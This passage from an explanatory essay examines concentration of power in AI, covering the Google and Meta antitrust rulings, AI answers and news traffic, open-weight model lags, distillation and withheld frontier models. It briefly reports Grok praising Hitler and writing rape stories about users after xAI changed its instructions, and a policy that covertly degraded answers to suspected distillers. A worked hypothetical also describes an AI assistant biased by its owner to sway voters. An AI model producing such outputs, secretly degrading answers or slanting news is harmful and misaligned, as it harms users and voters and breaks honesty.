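He instead banned exclusive contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, Google's AI chatbot. Google may still pay a phone maker to make its search engine the default, but it cannot require the phone maker to keep that default for more than a year or to exclude competitors. It must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its results, and sell them search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. The order lasts six years. Google had asked for three and the government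 for up to ten.

Mehta accepted that Google's payments discouraged phone makers and browser developers from trying other search engines. He thought banning the payments could hurt the companies that received them and might help Google. Apple said it would probably keep Google as the default because its customers preferred Google, which would then save tens of billions of dollars. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing the payments could put Firefox out of business. Companies that might have competed with Google or promoted its rivals had come to depend on its money, which made the monopoly harder to end.

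### The weight the court gave to AI

No witness at the original trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Judge Mehta wrote that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte", but he cited competition from AI as a reason to let the payments continue.

The evidence for such competition was mixed. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and ChatGPT was handling about 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025, compared with 140 million for Google's Gemini app. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were using chatbots. But no competitor had taken search market share from Google. Google's American searches had risen by 1.5 to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries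 above its results. People also seldom used chatbots for shopping, and shopping searches are especially valuable to advertisers.

Chatbots also need search engines. A model's weights do not contain today's news, so developers use a method called grounding, in which the model bases its answer on pages a search system has just retrieved. An OpenAI executive estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT involves uncommon queries, for which Google has the most data.

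Mehta was partly relying on a new technology to end Google's monopoly, as defenders of the continuity view describe. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* predicts instead that Google can use its search monopoly to dominate AI too. Mehta tried to guard against this by including the Gemini app in his ban on exclusive contracts, and he said he would reconsider the payments if competition did not recover. He did not stop Google from favouring its own AI products on its own services.

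### Appeals, and a different result for Meta

Mehta issued the final judgment on 5 December 2025, and both sides appealed (Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, 2025). Google argues that it won its users by building a better search engine, and that its contracts left phone makers and browser developers free to promote competitors (Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*). The federal government has asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and to bar Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google is still "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To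 Be Default*).

The parties are working out how to carry out the remedies. In November 2026, the technical committee overseeing the remedies told Mehta that Google could supply search results to AI companies while blocking their use for grounding, according to *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026). If the court adopts that restriction, chatbot developers may gain little from the remedy, since grounding is probably their main reason for wanting search results.

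Meta, the owner of Facebook, won its own monopoly case in November 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, whatever its position in the past, and had not done so. The FTC defined the market as social networks for keeping up with friends and family. Boasberg found that people now used Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos from strangers, and that the apps competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time.

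The Meta ruling supports the continuity view better than the Google ruling does. TikTok grew quickly despite the network effects that were supposed to protect Facebook, because people could enjoy its videos without having friends on it. But the competitors that led the court to find that Meta had no monopoly were also very large. TikTok developed under the Chinese company ByteDance, and Google owns YouTube. A court can find that no single company has a monopoly even when a few companies decide how to rank most of what people see.

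The appeals court will hear arguments in both cases in January 2027 (Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

### Answers instead of links

A traditional search engine sends people to pages that other people wrote, but an AI answer can make the visit unnecessary. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center found that people who saw an AI Overview were half as likely to click on a link as those who didn't. They ended their browsing session after 26% of searches with an overview, compared with 16% of searches without one. Demsas, who reports these figures in The Argument, also cites a study from early 2026 in which AI Overviews reduced clicks to other websites by 38%. The share of searches that led to no click rose from 54% to 72%.

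The overviews may not have caused the whole difference Pew found, because Google may show them more often for simple questions, which people would have answered with fewer clicks anyway. But the later study's results point the same way. Google claims that AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. That audience includes people who never open a chatbot. In surveys the article cites, only 9% of Americans planned to use a language model to research the 2026 midterm elections, and only 4.5% of British respondents had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote.

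Publishers have little power over how Google uses their content. The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google give them more choice, but he refused because the request had nothing to do with Google's illegal contracts. Under the English licensing laws, an unlicensed printer could lose his press. A publisher that loses search traffic can still publish anything, but may no longer earn enough from readers to pay for its reporting.

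### Which publishers the answers cite

AI answers also affect how the remaining attention is divided among publishers. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared the websites people visit with those AI systems cite. The study used Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata to identify the owners of 9,761 websites, most of them news outlets, and combined these records with estimates of web traffic. It covers the 77 countries with at least five identifiable owners.

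Carragher measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which regulators use to assess mergers. It is the sum of the squares of each owner's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The HHI is 100² = 10,000 when one owner has the whole market, and 10 × 10² = 1,000 when ten owners have equal shares. Squaring the shares gives large owners more weight. Britain has 215 owners in the data but an HHI of 1,877, because the BBC has 40% of the traffic, which alone contributes 1,600 points. Turkey has only 26 owners but a lower HHI of 1,360.

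Carragher measured citations using a commercial dataset of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Google AI Overviews and Grok. A smaller dataset added Perplexity and another version of GPT. In the typical country, the five main systems' citations were more concentrated among owners than web traffic was, by factors ranging from 1.11 for Grok to 1.79 for Gemini. The systems' citations also resembled one another more than they resembled the public's web traffic. The most-cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

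Carragher then compares two changes to the American news market. The first is Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, a deal worth more than $110 billion that put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Carragher estimates that combining the companies' outlets raises the HHI by 9.9%. The second is a hypothetical in which all unpaid search traffic passes through AI Overviews and attention follows their citations, which would raise the index by 33.3%. A market with an HHI of 1,500 is as concentrated as one with 6.7 owners of equal size. The merger would reduce that number of owners to about 6.1, and the AI scenario would reduce it to 5.

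The merger estimate adds together shares of traffic that the two companies already have. The AI estimate depends on several further assumptions:

- Every search that now leads people to news sites would go through an AI Overview, and almost none do so today. If overviews already handle many of these searches, some of the increase may have happened already.
- Readers would visit outlets in proportion to how often AI Overviews cite them. But people click on only about one cited link in twenty, and they may choose familiar names.
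- The questions in the dataset would represent what people ask about the news. They come from the "People also ask" boxes in Google's results, and most are in English.
- The outlets with known owners would represent the rest. Only 1,653 of the 4,584 news sites that AI systems cited had an identified owner.

Each AI answer also cites only a few sources, so some extra concentration may be unavoidable. Carragher presents the AI results as hypotheses to test with data collected over time. The 33.3% is therefore best read as what could happen if people relied completely on AI Overviews, and the study does not show that AI has already changed the market more than the merger.

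### From attention to votes

The HHI measures how a market is divided among owners, which is only indirectly related to their power over voters. In 2018 the economist Andrea Prat proposed an index that measures this power more directly. He defined a media organisation's power as its ability to change how people vote by biasing its reporting. His index calculates an upper limit on that power from the share of each voter's attention that the organisation receives.

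A voter's attention share for a source is the fraction of her news time that she spends on it. The source's overall attention share is the average of these shares across voters. Suppose an election has three voters, and each gets some news from the same AI assistant.

| Voter | Minutes of news a day | Minutes through the assistant | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| B | 60 | 6 | 10% |
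| C | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The assistant accounts for 21 of the 120 minutes, or 17.5% of the market. Its average attention share is 40%, because each voter counts equally, including voter A, who follows little news. A measure based on total time would understate the influence of a source that matters most to people who hardly follow the news.

A simplified calculation shows how attention could become power. Suppose the assistant's owner makes it report only good news about one candidate, while every other source is honest. Let *s* be the fraction of honest news that is good for the candidate, and *a* the voter's attention share for the assistant. If she believes everything she reads, the fraction of good news she sees is

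*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

Suppose a voter supports a candidate if more than half of the news she sees about the candidate is good, and her AI assistant shows her only good news. If she gives the assistant 40% of her attention, she would support a candidate for whom only 17% of honest news was good, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.17 is just over 0.5. If she gives it 10%, the candidate would need about 44%. If she gives it more than 50%, the assistant's owner could win her vote for any candidate.

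In the example, the owner controls voter A completely but has little influence over B and C, who can outvote A, so the 40% average is a weaker measure of the owner's power over the election than it seems. The calculation also assumes that voters never suspect bias, so it exaggerates the owner's influence over anyone who does.

Prat's approach also draws attention to the power of the company that runs an AI assistant, which Carragher's index leaves out. If an assistant summarises ten newspapers with ten owners, the newspapers look diverse, but one company chooses which reports the assistant uses and how it words them. A person who gets all her news this way gives that company 100% of her attention to news, however many newspapers the assistant cites.

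### How far can an owner steer the answers?

Journalists in countries with more concentrated news ownership report more pressure from owners, according to Carragher. An AI company can influence answers more directly, by changing a model's training or the written instructions the model receives before each conversation. The company does not have to persuade an editor or presenter to cooperate.

xAI tried this with Grok in 2025. It instructed the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims and to assume that opinions from the media were biased. Within days, Grok was producing praise for Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and writing graphic rape stories about particular users. Musk and xAI had to reverse many of the changes.

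Demsas attributes Musk's difficulties to the text that models learn from, which includes a lot of journalism and academic writing with broadly liberal values. She reports in The Argument that her colleague Kelsey Piper asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek the same 15 questions. The models all tended to express liberal, secular values, even in languages whose speakers often do not share them.

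Grok's failure is only weak evidence that owners cannot steer their models. A New York Times analysis that Demsas cites found that Grok had moved to the right on government and the economy, though not on most social questions. The 2025 changes also produced results so extreme that users noticed at once. Users would find it much harder to notice if a company made its model slightly more favourable to one party's economic policies.

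Governments may also influence models they do not own by controlling much of what people publish in a language. CSIS describes a study that found models gave more favourable answers about governments when asked in the languages of countries with little media freedom. For China, 75.3% of the Chinese-language answers were more favourable to the government than the English ones.

Citations show a similar but less certain pattern. In Carragher's data, 16.7% of citations to a country's own news outlets went to state-controlled media when people asked in the local language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Most of the difference came from Russia and China. State-controlled outlets received about as many citations as their traffic predicts, while commercial outlets of similar size received only 61% as many. So the study is better evidence that AI systems under-cite large commercial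 outlets than that they over-cite state media.

### Do language models return influence to experts?

In his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts and elites to ordinary people, and that language models, which he calls a "technocratising force", will partly reverse this. Many people would welcome this shift. John Burn-Murdoch developed the idea in a Financial Times column quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He groups AI with radio and television, which favoured established voices because few could afford to broadcast, and contrasts it with TikTok and the printing press.

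English printing doesn't fit this division well, because the law kept it closed for generations. But Williams's argument doesn't depend on the historical comparison. Developers train models to give answers that agree with mainstream experts, and Demsas argues that even the models' mistakes tend towards conventional opinion. A person who once relied on a conspiracy theorist's videos may get better information from a chatbot.

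CSIS reports two findings that suggest caution. The company Forum AI tested language models with questions about the 2026 midterms and found a significant flaw in 90% of cases. It defined flaws broadly, to include factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets. In another study, after people received incorrect information from a model, their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 40% to 76%. The share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%.

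The second study suggests that people believe AI answers readily enough for errors or deliberate bias to matter. It does not show that a model could change firmly held political views, which is harder than convincing someone of a wrong answer to a question they were unsure about. German radio propaganda in the 1930s also worked best on people who already shared its prejudices.

Williams thinks experts will regain influence, but they would not control it, because it would depend on developers continuing to train models to agree with experts. xAI's instructions to Grok show that an owner can decide to do otherwise. Williams could therefore be right about the effect of today's models, and concentrated ownership could still be dangerous.

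### AI agents as the next gatekeepers

AI companies are now selling agents, which can carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant or comparing insurance plans. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarises a report on these agents from the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released agents for consumers. Each company hopes that one assistant will replace the dozens of apps and websites people now use to shop, read the news and deal with government.

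Colville mainly argues that the risk is similar to that of past monopolies, as the title of the institute's report, *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, suggests. He expects the companies that control phones, browsers, email and online shops to use them to promote their own agents. Google can connect its assistant to 29 of its products and services, and Microsoft can connect Copilot to 18. A dominant company could then charge shops a high commission, favour businesses that pay it, or use personal data to set a different price for each customer. The owners of railways, telephone companies and search engines have all had chances to exploit the businesses that depended on them.

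ChatGPT's success suggests that existing giants won't always win. OpenAI had no phone, browser or search engine when it launched ChatGPT, yet by early 2025 ChatGPT was getting more than eight times as many daily queries as the Gemini app. However, people can try a second chatbot in a few minutes, and they may be less willing to replace an agent that already has their passwords, payment details and years of correspondence. A company that already runs their email and phone can give its own agent much of this information from the first day.

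AI agents could also give their owners a kind of control that earlier media owners lacked. A search engine can hide a shop or a news story, but the user still chooses what to do next. If people let an agent buy things and deal with public services for them, its owner could affect whether those transactions happen. Colville warns that this could turn influence over information into coercion. That would happen only if people depended on agents far more than they do now and couldn't easily switch.

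## DeepSeek and the developers who follow the AI leaders

The owner of an AI agent has less power over people who can switch to another company's agent, so it matters how many companies can build the models behind these agents. Very few seemed able to when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after reportedly spending more than $100 million to train it. Less than two years later, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, convinced many people that more companies could.

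### What V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, in December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, averaged the results of four tests and gave V3 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Earlier open-weight models had been much further behind. On a similar measure, Meta's Llama 2 had scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first such model, o1, four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. R1's release unsettled stock markets, because investors had assumed that only companies with enormous budgets could build such models.

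DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost just over $5 million. That figure left out the research DeepSeek needed to work out how to train such a good model so cheaply, which is a large omission because AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that OpenAI's published training costs leave out research too, and that anyone can now reproduce V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the research. Their first point is fair, but the second applies only to people who already have skilled engineers and access to a large cluster of chips, and they would be reproducing a model from 2024.

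### How far behind the followers are

Most of the leading open-weight developers are now Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM). Mistral, a French company, raised hopes of an open-weight rival to GPT-4 when it released Mixtral in December 2023, but OpenAI soon moved further ahead.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on many tests into one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 159.4. Kimi K2.6's score fell between those of two closed models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

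Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag for Epoch AI in three steps:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score.
2. They looked back for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. They counted the days between the two dates and averaged the results.

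The average was four months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

The result depends heavily on the meaning of "significantly better". ECI scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they required its main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points gives a similar figure. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equals about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

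Even these figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. The index also leaves out models that the leading companies have not released.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a lag of similar length when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier on tests in five fields (CAISI, 2026).

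*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models only on hacking skills, using 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A long attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

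AISI does not claim that open-weight models will keep up at this rate. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever measured, and no open-weight model it tested had matched them.

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking. Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months on a visual reasoning test about assembling IKEA furniture, a skill that developers are less likely to have trained for specifically.

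These lags are much shorter than those in earlier media. Bell's competitors had to wait about 17 years for its telephone patents to expire. But they could then build the same telephones Bell did, whereas by the time an AI follower catches up with one model, the leaders have usually released a better one. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

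### What a company needs to lead

Building the best AI model in the world requires advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their circuits. Goldstein and Salib consider the chip market much more concentrated than the market for AI models, though AMD, Intel and Google are trying to compete with Nvidia.

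American export controls add to this barrier by limiting the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and China is behind in making its own. Some developers get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. The Star Chamber also tried to control printing through the suppliers of printers, but a smith could make parts for a press in his workshop, and nobody can make an advanced AI chip that way.

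Epoch AI expects leading developers to soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, writes that the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model is in the billions. His figure is much higher than the $490 million Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, partly because he counts more than the final training run.

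Followers can raise money too. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, and by July it was worth $65 billion, according to CAISI. But its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, while Goldstein and Salib expected OpenAI's to exceed $13 billion. Z.ai therefore depends much more than OpenAI does on patient investors to pay for its next model.

The difference in compute is even more important. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Compute helps a company train bigger models, serve more customers and do research. Researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a method that improves a small model also works on a large one.

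Money also attracts staff. Epoch AI reports that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Experienced researchers know which unpublished methods work and which their employers have tried and abandoned, so a company that hires them can skip some experiments.

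A shortage of compute can encourage invention. DeepSeek has published influential methods, including one that reduces the memory a model needs while it answers and another that simplifies reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Trying a risky idea also costs less in a small training run. But Google and OpenAI developed most of the major advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks the richer companies will probably keep innovating faster, partly because some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

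### Copying methods and copying models

Developers can build on each other's discoveries. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI and Anthropic used it and, in Goldstein and Salib's view, overtook Google. This is the best evidence that a follower can become a leader, though both companies needed billions of dollars from investors to do it.

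Knowing that a system is possible is sometimes enough for other developers to build a similar one. After DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details of its method. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and used about half as much compute. Several companies likewise released reasoning models within months of o1.

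Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs or talk to one another. But the leaders can copy from the followers too, especially when the followers publish their models. And even if a company learned all of a rival's methods on the day the rival released a model, it would still have to train its own. If that took three months, the rival would have three more months to improve.

Distillation helps followers more directly, because they can train on a stronger model's answers. Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next fragment of text. These probabilities contain more information than the finished answer, but outsiders usually see only the answer.

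DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 83.9% and R1 scored 97.3%. A small model can learn some of what a larger one can do, but it falls further behind on harder problems.

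Those 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, which Epoch AI estimates could have provided 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in those examples.

Nobody knows how much compute distillation saves in general. It reduces the compute needed several-fold on some tests, and a hundredfold or more on the easier mathematics problems. Savings across a wide range of abilities are smaller. Distilled models often do worse on questions that require broad knowledge, and a model that must reason in many settings probably still needs its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

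Distillation also gives the leader some control over the follower. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen its product's answers to people who seemed to be using them to train competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it for changing the answers without telling users. A leader could go further and keep its best model from outsiders. Followers then could not distil it and would have less evidence about which research was worth copying. They could still do their own research, but the lags measured so far would be a poor guide to how long they would take to catch up.

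### Why yesterday's frontier opens and today's stays closed

Training a model of any fixed ability gets cheaper over time, because researchers find better methods and manufacturers make better chips. Suppose the best model in the world costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor *f* each year. After *t* years the cost is

$1 billion ÷ *f*ᵗ

If a $1 billion cost falls threefold a year, it will be about $111 million after two years ($1 billion ÷ 9). If it falls sixfold a year, it will be about $28 million ($1 billion ÷ 36). Many more companies and some governments could afford that.

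| Cost of training | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's best model, if costs fall threefold a year | $1 billion | $333 million | $111 million |
| Today's best model, if costs fall sixfold a year | $1 billion | $167 million | $28 million |
| The newest frontier model, if leaders keep their budgets constant | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The newest frontier model, if leaders triple their budgets every year | $1 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |

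The leaders can use the better methods too. If training costs fall threefold a year and a leader keeps spending $1 billion, in two years it will train a model that would cost $9 billion today. A follower with $111 million could then match only the leader's current model. If the leader instead triples its budget each year, it will spend $9 billion on its new model, 81 times the follower's budget.

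Goldstein and Salib cite Epoch AI research which found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. They also cite a 2024 estimate that the cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months. If both trends continued for two years, matching the original frontier models would take an eighth as much computing power, while training the new ones would cost eight times as much as training the originals did.

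DeepSeek V3 fits the first trend fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations and training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 6.4 times fewer. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, not a year after as Goldstein and Salib write, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.9 a year. The reported costs, $100 million for GPT-4 and $5 million for V3, imply a faster fall, by a factor of about 5.5 a year, but this comparison is less reliable because the two companies may not have counted the same expenses.

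Falling costs do not fully explain why the followers are so close. If a follower had a tenth of a leader's training budget and costs fell threefold a year, it would need about 2.1 years to match a given model. If costs fell sixfold a year, it would need about 15 months, but the measured lags are four to eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the ECI, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5 from August 2025, with about a tenth of the compute, though Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative. Distillation and copied methods probably explain part of the difference, and training aimed at the tests may explain some too. Some leaders also use compute badly. xAI's Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months later, yet scored only one point higher.

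Goldstein and Salib offer another reason why following the leaders is easy. A model's performance improves with compute according to a power law, so each improvement needs a much larger increase in compute than the last. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's errors by 10%. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would make only about 11% more errors. Many customers would accept that in exchange for a lower price. The difference would matter more in a cyberattack or a long piece of research, where one mistake can spoil all the later steps.

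Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot compete with them at the frontier. It expects export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China to keep the gap between American and Chinese developers from narrowing much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening. Epoch AI is less certain about the longer term, when China may make more of its own chips or another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models may change what developers need.

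### Will a few companies dominate the market?

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, and two companies would produce quantities *Q₁* and *Q₂*, the condition is

*C*(*Q₁* + *Q₂*) < *C*(*Q₁*) + *C*(*Q₂*)

A railway between two towns is a typical natural monopoly, since a second company would have to lay a second track. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has similar features, because a model is expensive to train but cheap to use. They also expect a company with more users to collect more data, improve its model and attract still more users, as Google did in search.

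Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, disagree. They compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so a second company can soon build a line for much less than the first. They also argue that user data no longer matters much. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so they need well-designed problems more than they need users. Customers may also keep paying for several models because they prefer one for writing code and another for mathematics.

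Their remaining argument is that training costs little compared with revenue. They describe a market in which a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering queries, and earns over $10 billion. These figures are a good argument against monopoly but a weaker one against domination by a few companies. If a whole market had that revenue and those query costs, about $5 billion would be left for training, which is enough for five companies to train a model each, or fewer once they had paid for research.

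Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, predicted in 2024 that a few companies would dominate. They are economists who study innovation, and they did not expect patents or secrecy to keep newcomers out for long. They thought the obstacle would be complementary assets, the things a company needs besides an invention in order to profit from it. For AI they list six:

- computing facilities
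- the capacity to run models for customers
- safety and governance procedures
- influence over the tests used to compare models
- large amounts of data that are not public
- feedback from users

Azoulay and colleagues point out that a few companies have often dominated fast-growing industries, such as personal computing and disk drives, even while prices fell and knowledge of the technology spread. They expected most new AI companies to build applications on the leaders' models, much as app developers depend on the companies that control smartphones.

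DeepSeek's success a few months later supported their view that secrecy would not last. It also showed that a newcomer with limited compute could build a model close to the best. But the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Goldstein and Salib analyse only the market for models and deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, which are the most important items on Azoulay and colleagues' list. If reinforcement learning has made user data less valuable, it has weakened one source of concentration while increasing the demand for compute. Several developers can compete while all relying on the same few suppliers.

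Azoulay and colleagues thought one likely way out was for a "rogue" technology giant to publish its models to weaken its competitors. Meta looked like that company in July 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models. But in April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model without the weights, though it planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Baidu, another Chinese company, became more open after R1 and published its ERNIE 4.5 model. Most of the pressure that Azoulay and colleagues hoped for from Meta now comes from Chinese developers, but they and their government could also turn against open models.

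Competition might not prevent concentrations of power either. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 where four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue and together account for about 6% of the world economy. Competition is so intense that each keeps only 1% of its revenue as profit. None of them could set a monopoly price, but Goldstein and Salib still call them "immensely powerful". In antitrust cases, courts look mainly for the power to raise prices or lower quality, so they might find nothing wrong with such a market.

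### Could more people build frontier models?

In *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, Jay Stanley (2025) asks which stages of AI development an outsider could afford. Anyone can start with public collections of web pages, though xAI also has posts from X that others cannot use. Pre-training is the most expensive stage, but new methods may let people train one model on computers in many different places. Post-training is cheaper, and many organisations could pay the tens of millions of dollars it cost at the time.

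Stanley thinks the cost of running finished models is rising, partly because people want them to process longer documents. In the standard design, a model compares every token with every other, so a document twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons. This favours companies with many chips.

Stanley concluded that the ability to train models was spreading. He relied partly on evidence that making models larger no longer improved them much, which looked plausible after GPT-4.5's disappointing release. Since then, the best score on the ECI has risen from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and the leaders have kept increasing their spending. His conclusion still holds for older levels of ability, but not for the frontier.

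Konwinski wants public funding, philanthropy and companies to support a "research commons", where scientists from different institutions could share compute, staff and advanced models. He compares it with the early internet. Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could build on, when telecommunications and computing companies had reasons to prefer closed systems. But Khoo's history of the internet shows that a few companies can still come to dominate a medium with open protocols. Using open protocols also costs far less than a frontier training run.

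Goldstein and Salib doubt that public money would add much competition, because private investors already spend so much on AI. Konwinski accepts that his proposed commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes it would explore designs and safety methods they overlook. It would also let researchers study advanced AI without working for one of the companies that sell it. But to do that work at the frontier, researchers would need access to the most capable models, which those companies can refuse to provide.

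## AI models kept from the public in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their most capable AI. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but reserved its strongest hacking abilities for a small group. OpenAI also published hundreds of mathematical papers by a model it had not released. A developer with a private model can do things its customers cannot. It can also use that model to build the next one, and the argument that a lead in AI will grow over time depends on this.

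### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a model card (a document that describes a model's abilities and risks) without selling the model.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's own maintainers. Anthropic attributes this ability to the model's general skill with code, since a model that can understand and change complicated software can also find its weaknesses. Any developer that improves its models' coding is therefore likely to face the same problem, even if it, like Anthropic, has not built a specialised hacking tool.

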